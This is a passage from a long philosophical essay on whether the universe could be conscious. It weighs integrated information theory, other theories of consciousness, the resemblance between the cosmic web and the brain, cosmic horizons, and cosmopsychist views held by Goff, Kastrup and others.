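Here q is the probability that the system would be in its present state if it had previously been in the state that best explains it, and q′ is the same probability after the cut. The factor p is the probability that the system was in that earlier state, if all earlier states were equally likely beforehand. A similar formula applies to the system's next state, and φₛ is the smaller of the two results, which in this example is the one for the earlier state.

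| | One pair | All four units |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a unit stays off, before the cut | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| The same chance after the weakest cut | 0.799 | 0.876 |
| Loss per unit, in bits | 0.253 | 0.121 |
| Loss for the whole system, in bits | 0.507 | 0.485 |
| Chance that the earlier state was also "all off" (p) | 0.465 | 0.304 |
| φₛ | 0.235 | 0.148 |

Marshall and colleagues report the value for all four units. Applying the same formula to A and B while C and D stay off gives the value for one pair. Each pair has a higher value than the four units together, so by the exclusion rule there are two tiny conscious systems and no larger one that includes them both.

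The group of four scores lower because less depends on the weak link and because a larger system has more possible pasts, so its present state doesn't indicate as clearly which one occurred.

We can replace the pairs with Ana's brain and Ben's. The two hemispheres of Ana's brain exchange signals through the thick bundle of fibres that split-brain surgery cuts. When she talks to Ben, her speech carries roughly 40 bits a second. If brains behave like the pairs, Ana and Ben together are slightly integrated, but less so than either brain, and the theory implies that there are two subjects in the room. Including the furniture, the Earth and the Andromeda galaxy only adds more weak links.

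### Why one brain is enough to exclude the universe

The exclusion rule is also IIT's version of the philosophical ban on nesting, so it revives the argument that conscious people rule out a conscious universe. That argument needs no measurements of the universe, and it works as well with a single dreaming mouse as with Ana. Ana's migraine shows that she is conscious, so under IIT the universe can't have a higher φₛ than every brain. If it did, the universe would be conscious and neither Ana nor the mouse would be.

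The argument doesn't cover the time before there were brains, but other parts of IIT do. In their review *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) write that the theory implies conscious systems fill all of space without gaps or overlaps, so every piece of matter belongs to exactly one system at a time. Nearly all of these systems have almost no content, and supporters call them "ontological dust". On this view, a gas cloud before the first stars consisted of an enormous number of minimal experiences, but the cloud as a whole was not conscious.

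IIT therefore implies that consciousness is about as widespread as panpsychists believe, but that the universe itself is not a subject. Critics have sometimes missed the second point. In 2013 the philosopher John Searle complained that the theory would leave consciousness "spread thinly like a jam across the universe". Koch and Tononi replied that there is "my consciousness, your consciousness, but nothing in between", as Barrett (2014) recounts in *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics*.

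*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) proves that some very simple systems can be single complexes however large they are. The units form a circle, and each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its next two neighbours clockwise. It turns on if an odd number of the three are on. With eight or more units, the whole circle is a complex whenever the number of units isn't a multiple of three, so a circle of a billion units is one. A universe arranged like this could be one subject despite its size, but ours contains tightly connected lumps, such as brains, with very little connecting them.

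An earlier attempt to put these ideas into physics leads to a similar conclusion. In *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, Tegmark (2015) proposed that a conscious system must store and process plenty of information, be largely independent of its surroundings, and not consist of nearly independent parts. The universe easily stores and processes enough information, and it is completely independent because it has no surroundings. But it does consist of nearly independent parts, which Tegmark ruled out because such parts would feel like separate conscious beings.

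### How far to trust the theory

The best-known evidence for IIT comes from experiments that stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response through the scalp. When people are awake, the response is varied and spreads widely. In deep sleep or under anaesthetic, it is simpler and stays near the site of the pulse. Doctors have used a measure based on these responses to assess patients with brain injuries.

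Barrett and colleagues think these results are encouraging, but they point out that other theories can explain them too. They distinguish strong IIT, the claim that experience everywhere is identical to the theory's mathematical quantities, from weak IIT, the search for measurements that correlate with consciousness in particular experiments. The evidence mostly supports the weak version, but only the strong version has implications for galaxies.

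The strong version also has mathematical problems. Its formulas require the probability of a system's next state given only its present state. But in the usual descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, and the theory has no agreed way of dealing with this. The formulas also require researchers to compare every possible way of dividing a system into units and time steps. Nobody has done that for any real physical system, and the published values of Φ are all for toy models. IIT also uses discrete units that change in discrete steps, whereas the most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields. Barrett and colleagues don't know whether anyone can solve these problems.

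The argument from one brain survives some of these criticisms, since it doesn't require anyone to calculate φₛ. But it assumes there is a fact about which system has the highest φₛ, and there can't be one if φₛ has no definite value for brains.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion rule is also the hardest part of the theory to defend by introspection, although they think it is a reasonable assumption. Ana can tell that her experience includes the sofa and not the wall behind her. This shows that *her* experience has limits, but it doesn't rule out a larger subject that has her experience along with other experiences, because things would seem the same to Ana either way.

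Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that exclusion makes consciousness depend on outside matter, although IIT also holds that an experience "exists for itself". If engineers connected Ana's brain to something more integrated, she could stop being conscious without any change inside her head. Barrett and colleagues reply that "exists for itself" means only that the experience doesn't depend on any observer's point of view.

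Without exclusion, the theory would allow any system with some integrated information to have its own experience, even if its parts had theirs. Neighbouring regions of space affect each other, so the universe might have a little integrated information, and the two-brain argument would no longer rule out a faintly conscious universe.

### Four other kinds of theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for attention and the brain broadcasts it to all these processes, so that you can remember it, talk about it and plan around it. Light from an exploding star doesn't meet these conditions. It spreads in every direction, but it hasn't competed with other information for attention, and the gas clouds it reaches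 don't use it to plan.

When you look at something, signals from your eyes first pass forward through the visual areas of the brain. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, you consciously see it only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The theory concerns feedback within a system that perceives, and the universe as a whole has nothing to perceive with. Feedback alone is not enough, so the theory doesn't count the Earth and the Moon pulling on each other, or the feedback in a thermostat, as a sign of consciousness.

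According to higher-order theories, a pain is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in pain. Astronomers represent the universe, but not as being in pain. Even if one did, the thought would be the astronomer's and not the universe's representation of itself.

Other researchers connect consciousness with life. They think the most basic feelings, such as hunger and breathlessness, help an organism keep its body within the narrow range of conditions it can survive. The universe doesn't keep itself within any such range. It has been expanding and cooling since the Big Bang, and no temperature is too low for it to survive.

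So the universe fails all four tests, unless we read them so loosely that thermostats pass too. If any of these theories is right about consciousness in general, the universe as a whole isn't conscious. But their supporters developed them by studying humans and other animals, often by comparing what people notice with what they miss. A theory could be right about humans and other animals and still not apply to a mind completely unlike ours. In that case, failing its test would show only that the universe isn't conscious in the way animals are.

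### The cosmic web and the brain

Pictures comparing a neuron with a map of galaxies are popular, and the two look alike. Gravity has pulled galaxies into clusters linked by long filaments and separated by huge, nearly empty voids. Cosmologists call this pattern the cosmic web.

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza and the neurosurgeon Alberto Feletti tested the resemblance between the brain and the cosmic web in *The Quantitative Comparison Between the Neuronal Network and the Cosmic Web* (2020). They compared thin slices of human cerebral cortex and cerebellum, which surgeons had removed to reach tumours, with slices of a computer simulation of a cube of space about 326 million light-years across.

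Vazza and Feletti first compared power spectra, which show how much of the variation in density comes from structures of each size. A photograph of gravel, for example, varies mostly at small scales, while one of sand dunes varies more at large scales. After a preliminary comparison, they aligned the two scales so that 1.6 millimetres of brain corresponded to the full width of the cube. The curves then matched well over a roughly hundredfold range of sizes. Clouds, tree branches and turbulent water gave noticeably different curves. In larger brain samples, the match broke down above one or two millimetres.

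Next they treated the brightest spots in each image as nodes and linked any two that were close enough together. Each node had on average about four links in the cosmic web, between two and four in the cerebellum, and about five in the cortex. They also measured clustering, how often two neighbours of the same node are linked to each other. In all the networks, clustering had peaks between 0.1 and 0.4. In a random network of the same size, it would be below 0.002.

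*AI-Assisted Geometric Analysis of Cultured Neuronal Networks* (2025) makes a similar comparison using laboratory-grown neurons and reports clustering of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for both networks. So the resemblance isn't limited to one set of samples, although the exact figures seem to depend on the samples and methods.

Vazza and Feletti link nodes that are near each other, whether or not a nerve fibre connects them. Two neurons that touch can therefore count as linked even if they exchange no signals. The method also leaves out long-distance connections, which they acknowledge are crucial to how brains are wired.

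The comparison gives almost no support to the idea that the universe is conscious. The tissue was dead, preserved in formalin and embedded in paraffin, but it still had all the structure the study measured, so that structure isn't enough for experience. The study also found the closest match with the cerebellum, the part of the brain that seems to contribute nothing to consciousness.

Some of the other similarities are even weaker evidence. About 77 per cent of the brain is water, and about 73 per cent of the universe's energy is dark energy, which drives its accelerating expansion. Potatoes are also more than three-quarters water. Vazza and Feletti mention estimates that the brain can store about 2.5 petabytes of information and that describing the cosmic web would take about 4.3 petabytes. But the amount of information needed to describe a thing is different from the amount it can hold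 in memory. A full description of a pebble's surface would be very long, even though a pebble has no memory.

Neurons also have parts suited to carrying signals, and galaxy clusters have nothing similar. *Exploring Connections Between Cosmos & Mind Through Six Interactive Art Installations* (2020), a paper on the visual resemblance, notes that a neuron has a membrane and a definite centre, while the edges of a filament of galaxies depend on where astronomers choose to draw them. Signals also enter a neuron at one end and leave at the other.

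Barrett also argues that gravity can't build complex structures alone, because it only attracts. The cosmic web suggests that this claim is a little too strong, but gravity hasn't produced anything like a nerve cell, which works by moving electric charges in and out through its membrane.

### Signals and horizons

A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years wide, and nothing travels faster than light, so a signal needs at least 100,000 years to cross it. A signal could have crossed the galaxy at most 138,000 times in the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang, while it could cross a brain that many times in about 23 minutes.

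The observable universe is more than 90 billion light-years across, and no signal has ever crossed it. Even if it stopped expanding today, a signal would take more than six times the universe's current age to cross it.

Slowness alone doesn't rule out a mind, since Schwitzgebel's slow aliens might think perfectly well given enough time. A defender could say that the universe hasn't yet had time to form its first thought, but cosmic horizons make this reply much less promising.

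One kind of horizon is the edge of the observable universe. It is now about 46 billion light-years away, even though light has had only 13.8 billion years to travel, because space kept expanding while the light was on its way. Suppose two galaxies lie on opposite sides of our sky, each 30 billion light-years from us. We can see both, but they are 60 billion light-years apart, so light from each has not yet reached the other.

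The other kind marks the distance beyond which light leaving a galaxy today will never reach us, because the universe's expansion is speeding up. This limit is roughly 16 or 17 billion light-years away, and about 95 per cent of the volume of the observable universe lies beyond it. We can still see many galaxies there, but only by light that left them long ago. The whole universe may be much larger than the part we can observe, and is possibly infinite.

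Horizons are a serious problem for a cosmic mind that works like a global workspace, because most of the universe could never receive the broadcast. Quantum entanglement doesn't solve this, since nobody can use it to send a signal. Horizons are less of a problem under IIT, which counts the whole circle of a billion units as a complex even though distant units affect each other only through a long chain of neighbours. IIT instead excludes the universe because the universe's parts include brains.

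Neither these distances nor the similarity between galaxies and neurons affects Roelofs's principle of Experience Inheritance. If every whole has the bare experiences of its parts, the universe has Ana's migraine because Ana is part of it, and no signal has to travel anywhere. Strong IIT does contradict the principle, because under its exclusion rule a system has no experience if it overlaps one with a higher φₛ. That conflict doesn't depend on anything astronomers have measured.

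### Hossenfelder's loophole

In *Maybe the Universe Thinks. Hear Me Out* (2022), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder begins with the universe's resemblance to the brain and imagines that clusters of galaxies are its neurons. She says that a signal from our cluster takes about 11 million years to reach its nearest neighbour, M81. Since the Big Bang there has been time for about a thousand successive one-way signals, which she compares to three minutes of activity in a brain. (Waiting for replies would cut the number to about six hundred.) The expansion of the universe will make communication harder. She concludes that if the universe is thinking, "it isn't thinking very much".

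As a way round the problem, she suggests that space might contain tiny shortcuts between places we think of as far apart, which would make the universe much better connected than it looks. Physicists usually assume that things can affect distant places only by affecting the places in between, but this may not hold at the smallest scales. The physicists Fotini Markopoulou and Lee Smolin estimated that there could be as many as 10³⁶⁰ of these shortcuts, compared with about 10¹⁵ connections in a human brain.

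Hossenfelder says there is "absolutely zero evidence" that such shortcuts exist, or that they would allow the universe to think if they did. She claims that a thinking universe is compatible with everything we know. This usefully corrects anyone who says that physics has proved the idea impossible, but it gives no reason to believe the idea, since many things that nobody believes are also compatible with everything we know.

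The number of connections is also weaker evidence than it seems. She says the shortcuts would be too small for even an elementary particle to pass through, so it is unclear what signals they could carry. Connections also need the right arrangement. A brain in which every neuron was joined to thousands of others at random would have plenty of connections but would probably be useless.

Supporters of IIT would have a further problem if the shortcuts made the universe more integrated than any brain. The exclusion rule would then imply that only the universe as a whole is conscious, so Ana would not be conscious and could not feel a migraine.

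## Arguments that begin with the universe instead of its parts

The universe isn't organised like a brain, but cosmopsychists don't think it needs to be in order to be conscious. They try to explain why people are conscious by supposing that the universe is.

Cosmopsychists infer that the universe is conscious because they think this would explain human minds, much as someone might infer from a puddle that the pipe above it leaks. Unlike the part-to-whole argument, this inference doesn't need a rule about when wholes share the properties of their parts, but cosmopsychists do have to show that a conscious universe explains human minds better than other explanations do.

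Most cosmopsychists begin by arguing against physicalism because it is the main rival to their view. Stewart-Williams couldn't use their argument without giving up his premise that minds are the activity of brains.

### Goff's route to a conscious universe

Philip Goff sets out a clear version of the argument in *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation* (2021). In outline:

1. The physical facts don't guarantee that anyone is conscious, so physicalism is false.
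2. Consciousness isn't something non-physical that acts on the brain, so dualism is false.
3. So human consciousness depends on a more basic consciousness in the physical world itself.
4. It doesn't depend on the consciousness of particles.
5. So it depends on the consciousness of the universe.

Goff argues against physicalism by claiming that we can coherently conceive of a creature with a body and brain exactly like Ana's but no experience. He takes this as a good reason to think such a creature is possible. If it is, Ana's physical make-up doesn't guarantee her migraines. Physicalists usually reject the step from conceivable to possible, and the rest of the argument works only if they are wrong.

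The case against dualism comes from neuroscience. If a non-physical pain made Ana put her hand to her head, something in her brain would happen without a physical cause. Goff points out that neuroscientists don't find such events.

To avoid both views, Goff uses an idea from Bertrand Russell. Physics describes what mass does, since bodies with mass attract each other and resist acceleration, but not what mass is. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff explores the proposal that mass is, in its own nature, a form of consciousness. Consciousness would then belong to the physical world without being an extra force in it.

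Many panpsychists would add that particles have simple experiences that add up to Ana's. Goff objects that he can make sense of this only by comparing her mind to a party. A party is nothing more than people enjoying themselves together, and if you ask whether there is a party next door, you only want to know what the people are doing. If Ana's mind were like that, "Ana is anxious" would just be a convenient way of talking about particles, but when you ask how Ana feels, you want to know about Ana herself.

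Goff thinks a conscious universe allows a better comparison. When you look at a tomato, the red patch you see is one aspect of your whole visual experience, yet it is fully real. If the universe is the one basic thing, as priority monists believe, and is also conscious, then Ana's mind could be an aspect of the universe's mind and still be fully real.

These last steps are open to doubt even if physicalism and dualism are both false. Goff says only tentatively that his two comparisons cover all the options, and Roelofs's account of how wholes inherit experiences may be a third. The comparison with the red patch also requires one subject to be an aspect of another. Goff admits that we can't imagine this, but replies that we can't imagine a four-dimensional object either. This reply isn't very reassuring, because mathematicians can prove that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners and 32 edges,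 and nobody can describe a subject within a subject as precisely.

### Three other versions

The environmental philosopher Freya Mathews reaches cosmopsychism by asking what makes a physical thing real and not an illusion, rather than by starting from the problem of consciousness. In *Panpsychism as Paradigm*, Mathews (2011) argues that solidity, meaning that a body keeps other bodies out, isn't enough, because illusory bodies could also appear to keep one another out. She concludes that a real thing must have some inner presence to itself, as a person does. But things like mountains lack the definite boundaries that subjects have, since it is partly up to us where one mountain ends and the next begins. So she suggests that the subject is physical reality as a whole.

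Her point about boundaries is a good reason not to think each mountain has a mind. But it leads to a cosmic subject only if being real requires an inner life, and a physicalist can say that a real mountain differs from an illusory one just by existing.

Nagasawa and Wager deliberately claim much less. They call their proposal a blueprint and argue only that it has advantages over panpsychism. If matter has no smallest parts, for example, panpsychists have no basic particles to credit with consciousness, but there is still a universe to credit with it. Nagasawa and Wager don't assume that the cosmos is a subject, and even allow that its basic properties might be mere ingredients of experience. They answer the objection that the universe shows no sign of consciousness by pointing out that particles don't either. This is a fair answer to panpsychists, but it may lead everyone else to reject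 both views.

Itay Shani's 2015 version, which Kastrup (2018) summarises in *The Universe in Consciousness*, is more ambitious. For Shani, the conscious cosmos is the only ultimate thing. It has a hidden side, which is creative activity, and an outward side, which we observe as the physical world. Individual subjects are like vortices in an ocean. Each gets its particular character from what happens locally, but its capacity for experience and its sense of being an "I" come from the whole. The smallest vortices are particles, which combine to form larger subjects such as people. Shani still builds human minds from smaller ones, but he thinks this is possible because they all belong to the same ocean.

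### How could one mind become many?

Every cosmopsychist has to explain how one cosmic mind could give rise to billions of minds that don't share its point of view. Philosophers call this the decombination problem, because it reverses the panpsychist's problem of combining small minds into large ones.

If the universe has an experience that corresponds to everything physical, including Ana's brain, then some portion of that experience might correspond to her migraine. This leaves open why there is also Ana, who feels the migraine and knows nothing of the rest of the universe's experience.

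Goff concedes that we can conceive of a conscious universe with no conscious parts, which damages his earlier view. If conceiving of Ana's body without experience shows that her experience is more than her body, then conceiving of a conscious universe without Ana should show that her mind is more than an aspect of the universe's mind.

Ana can't find out what Ben is thinking by concentrating harder. If their minds are two regions of one mind, something must keep their thoughts private from each other.

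It can even seem contradictory for Ana's point of view to be part of a larger one, a difficulty the philosopher Sam Coleman raised for panpsychists. If one subject sees only red and another sees only blue, no single subject can have both points of view, because it would have to see only red and also only blue. Likewise, a cosmic mind that sees everything can't have the point of view of a subject that sees only red. The distinction between additive and systemic properties removes the contradiction, since a larger subject could share the experience of red without seeing *only* red. But the distinction doesn't explain why any subject sees only red.

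Nagasawa and Wager compare the cosmic consciousness to a visual experience, which has a left half and a right half but is more basic than either. The comparison shows that an experience can have parts. But cosmopsychists also have to explain how a cosmic consciousness could give rise to people with experiences of their own, and the left half of your visual field isn't a person who sees only what is on the left.

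According to Kastrup, Shani argues that experience becomes more intense and focused within each vortex, which leaves the vortex absorbed in itself and unaware of the ocean. Kastrup objects that focusing on one thing doesn't cut off the rest, since he still sees what is around the letters he is typing while he concentrates on them. He also doubts that an electron has enough going on in it to be self-absorbed.

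For Mathews, individual selves are systems that work to keep themselves going. A cat looks for food and resists damage, while a rock does neither. This is a good way to tell where one organism ends and another begins, but it doesn't explain why a cat that has to find its own food couldn't share the universe's point of view.

### New subjects with old experiences

In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff tries to solve the problem by adding laws of nature. He calls the result hybrid cosmopsychism. When the right physical conditions occur, a new subject comes into existence with experiences that previously belonged to the universe. Those experiences return to the universe when the subject ceases to exist, perhaps at death.

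Goff illustrates this with a witch who passes her headaches on to strangers. Each headache leaves the witch and moves to a stranger, who then has the very same headache rather than a similar one.

The theory needs laws to determine where new subjects appear and to "thin out" the experience they receive. If the universe's experience matches the complete physics of Ana's brain, it must be enormously detailed, but her own experience contains nothing about individual calcium ions. So she must receive only the aspects that match the large-scale flow of information in her brain. Goff compares this to starting with a view of a lake with trees and birds, and ending up with one subject who sees only the lake and another who sees only the trees and birds.

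To show what such laws might look like, he borrows the exclusion rule of integrated information theory to pick out the new subjects. He has to exempt the universe from the rule so that Ana and the universe can both be conscious.

The hybrid view has two advantages. Once the laws are in place, a conscious universe without Ana is no longer conceivable if her brain meets their conditions. The view also fits what we observe of brains. If a completely new kind of experience appeared in Ana's head, we might expect her neurons to start behaving differently. On Goff's view, the properties that drive the neurons stay the same, and only the thing that has them changes.

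Goff's view also avoids giving the universe contradictory beliefs. The universe has neither Ana's nor Ben's belief about the last bus, because the thinned-out experience that makes up a human thought belongs only to the human being.

But Goff's explanation depends almost entirely on the laws, and he describes only what they would have to achieve. A dualist could also add laws linking certain brain states to certain experiences. Goff answers that his picture is simpler because all its basic properties are of one kind. That is a reasonable advantage, but his laws still have to create new subjects and give each one exactly the right aspects of cosmic experience.

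In the part-to-whole argument, the universe inherits consciousness from its parts. On the hybrid view, the universe is conscious but doesn't inherit consciousness this way. Ana's migraine, for example, belongs to her instead of the universe.

### Kastrup and dissociation

Bernardo Kastrup takes Shani's theory as his starting point, but presents his own view as a rival to cosmopsychism, physicalism and panpsychism. He is an idealist who thinks that only one consciousness exists, and that everything else is something happening in it, just as a dance is the dancer moving. In his view, the universe is how this cosmic consciousness looks from the outside, rather than a physical object that has a mind. Stars and rocks are how its thoughts look, and living bodies are how its separated parts look.

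Kastrup draws on psychiatry to explain how the parts became separate. People with dissociative identity disorder seem to have several centres of awareness, called alters. Kastrup pictures a mind as a network in which thoughts, feelings and memories evoke one another. Normally, a chain of associations leads from any item to any other. In severe dissociation, some of the links disappear, so one cluster can no longer evoke the rest. He proposes that the same thing has happened in cosmic consciousness, and that you and I are alters of it. On this view, we can't read each other's thoughts because no chain of associations connects them.

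Kastrup cites several kinds of clinical evidence. In 2015 Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel reported on a German woman with dissociative identity disorder, some of whose alters said they were blind. When a blind alter was in control, recordings from her scalp didn't show the usual brain activity for sight, even though her eyes were open. The activity came back when a sighted alter took over. In a 2014 study, Yolanda Schlumpf and colleagues scanned patients with the disorder and actors imitating it, and found clear differences between the two groups. Kastrup also cites an old case study by the psychologist Morton Prince, in which one alter of his patient "Miss Beauchamp" seemed to stay active while another was in control.

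The report of the blind alters concerns one patient, and her alters took turns. It shows that one person's visual processing can change dramatically, but not that two subjects existed at the same time. The scans suggest that patients aren't simply acting, but we can't infer how many subjects there are from a difference in brain activity. Only cases like Miss Beauchamp's bear directly on that question, and the evidence in them is what patients say and do, which might be much the same for a single subject with badly disconnected memories. Psychiatrists also disagree about how far suggestion by therapists contributes to the disorder.

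If alters really are separate subjects, Kastrup has an example of one mind dividing into several, which other cosmopsychists lack. But every known case involves a brain, and cosmic consciousness is supposed to have divided before there were any brains. It is also unclear whether a patient with several alters still has an overall mind that surrounds them, and Kastrup needs cosmic consciousness to go on existing around us because he thinks its thoughts cause our perceptions.

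The boundary around each alter must also be selective, stopping your thoughts from reaching me by association while letting the thoughts outside me produce my experience of a tree. Kastrup points out that feelings people have dissociated from can still affect their behaviour, so this combination is at least possible. But the missing links in his network only represent the separation, and don't explain why a cluster of thoughts that loses its links should become a separate subject.

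### Is there any work for a cosmic mind?

The physicist Sean Carroll raises an objection that applies even if the decombination problem has a solution. *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (Simpson, 2024) quotes his argument that we understand the basic laws of physics, even though we don't fully understand consciousness. Physicists may not have a theory of everything, but Carroll thinks their equations cover everything in everyday life, including brains. So if a cosmic mind changed how the particles in Ana's brain move, those equations would be wrong, and if it didn't, it would have no effect.

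Goff can answer that a cosmic mind isn't an additional influence on particles. If mass is a form of consciousness, then consciousness does whatever mass does. This avoids any conflict with physics, but physics then can't provide evidence for the view, since particles would move the same way if mass had some other nature.

Simpson replies to Carroll by asking what laws of physics are. He considers three answers, and argues that each one brings mind back in:

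- Laws might govern matter from outside. Simpson thinks it is then hard to explain why they suit life so well without a divine lawmaker.
- Laws might just be the best summary of what happens. But human standards of simplicity would then help to decide which summary is best.
- Laws might describe the powers that things have by nature, as salt has the power to dissolve. Powers are directed towards results, which introduces something like purpose.

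Simpson prefers the account based on powers, and applies it to Louis de Broglie and David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions and a single wave function guides all of them. He takes the wave function to represent one power that belongs to the universe as a whole. He also adopts hylomorphism, Aristotle's idea that a living thing is matter organised by a form. In his cosmic hylomorphism, the universe has a form that directs its particles towards life and complexity, although they still move exactly as the equations predict. He suggests that having this form makes the universe more like a conscious organism than a machine.

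This is a good answer to the charge that a cosmic mind would have to break the laws of physics, but a much less persuasive reason to believe in one. Salt has a power directed towards dissolving, but it doesn't intend to dissolve. Simpson reports that the philosopher George Molnar thought physical powers were directed in this way and saw no reason to call particles conscious. The argument about summaries is also weak. People choose the scale of a map, but that doesn't mean mountains are partly made of minds. Carroll prefers a different interpretation of quantum mechanics, and Simpson leaves the decombination problem for later work.

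Simpson's claim that the universe aims at life relies on fine-tuning, the finding that certain numbers in physics must lie within very narrow ranges for life to be possible. Goff argues that they lie within those ranges because life is valuable, and he has developed a version of cosmopsychism in which the universe itself has goals. He rejects the alternative that there are many universes and ours is a lucky one. He argues that if your aunt wins all night at a casino, that isn't evidence that the casino was full, because the other gamblers don't affect her luck. Defenders of many universes reply that the comparison is unfair, since we could only have found ourselves in a universe that permits life. The biologist Jerry Coyne has complained that nobody can test panpsychism, and this objection is even stronger against a universe with goals, because we don't know what such a mind would want. Goff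 keeps this argument separate from his account of human consciousness, which he says doesn't require the cosmos to have intelligence or agency. In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he described becoming an unorthodox Christian who believes in a God of limited power, so a universe with its own goals may no longer be his preferred explanation.

### What would it be like to be the universe?

Cosmopsychists disagree widely about what the universe experiences, as Paul Marshall describes in *What is it like to be the universe?* (2025). In 2017 Goff thought the universe's consciousness was plausibly "simply a mess", because natural selection, which organises animal minds, has never organised the universe. At the other extreme, the idealist Timothy Sprigge believed in a single, eternal experience that includes everyone's and is contented, even joyful.

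Marshall points out that the universe could perceive a great deal even though it has no eyes or ears. Our senses leave out most of what is there, and our eyes mainly collect light from the surfaces of things. A mind that perceived everything directly might see through an apple instead of seeing only its skin.

Marshall favours a highly advanced cosmic mind because of what mystics report. He quotes Jean Houston, who recalled feeling at the age of six that she knew everything and *was* everything. David Spangler recalled that at seven he seemed to see the universe from the inside, as if it were his own body. Marshall argues that if such people really do share the universe's experience, then that experience is clear, joyful and loving. Some mystics also describe many all-inclusive minds, each containing the others, so Marshall suggests that there may be many cosmic subjects.

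The scholar R. C. Zaehner objected that a human being can't literally be identical with the universe. Marshall answers that Houston was, on this view, more deeply a wider consciousness, and that nobody need claim the six-year-old on the windowsill was identical with the universe. This avoids the absurdity, but only by assuming that the wider consciousness exists.

Marshall warns that researchers may select the accounts that suit them, that mystics may struggle to describe what happened, and that imagery from astronomy may come from the mystic's culture. Houston and Spangler also published their accounts more than thirty years after the events. More importantly, people can feel that they know everything when they don't, and the passages Marshall quotes from Houston and Spangler contain no new fact that someone could have checked, such as one about a distant star. The joy could belong entirely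 to the child. These reports are good evidence that people sometimes feel at one with the universe, but very weak evidence about what the universe feels.

### How much an explanation can establish

We can accept an explanation without observing what it describes, but only if it is better than the alternatives. Goff's argument therefore requires four claims to be true: physicalism is false, dualism is false, particles' minds don't make up ours, and a conscious universe is the best explanation left. If each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. Someone who thinks physicalism is probably true should give a much lower figure.

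The best explanations also predict something new. In the 1840s, astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing another planet existed, and then found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. Cosmopsychists have no comparable prediction. Goff counts the fact that brains obey the ordinary laws of physics in favour of his hybrid view, but physicalists expect that too.

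A conscious universe can be a reasonable hypothesis for someone who has already rejected physicalism and dualism, and who finds it harder to explain how small minds combine than how a large one divides. A physicalist has no such reason to accept it. Even for those who accept it, the universe may not be conscious in the way the part-to-whole argument was meant to show. Nagasawa and Wager's cosmos might not be a subject, and the universe in Goff's hybrid theory doesn't feel Ana's migraine.
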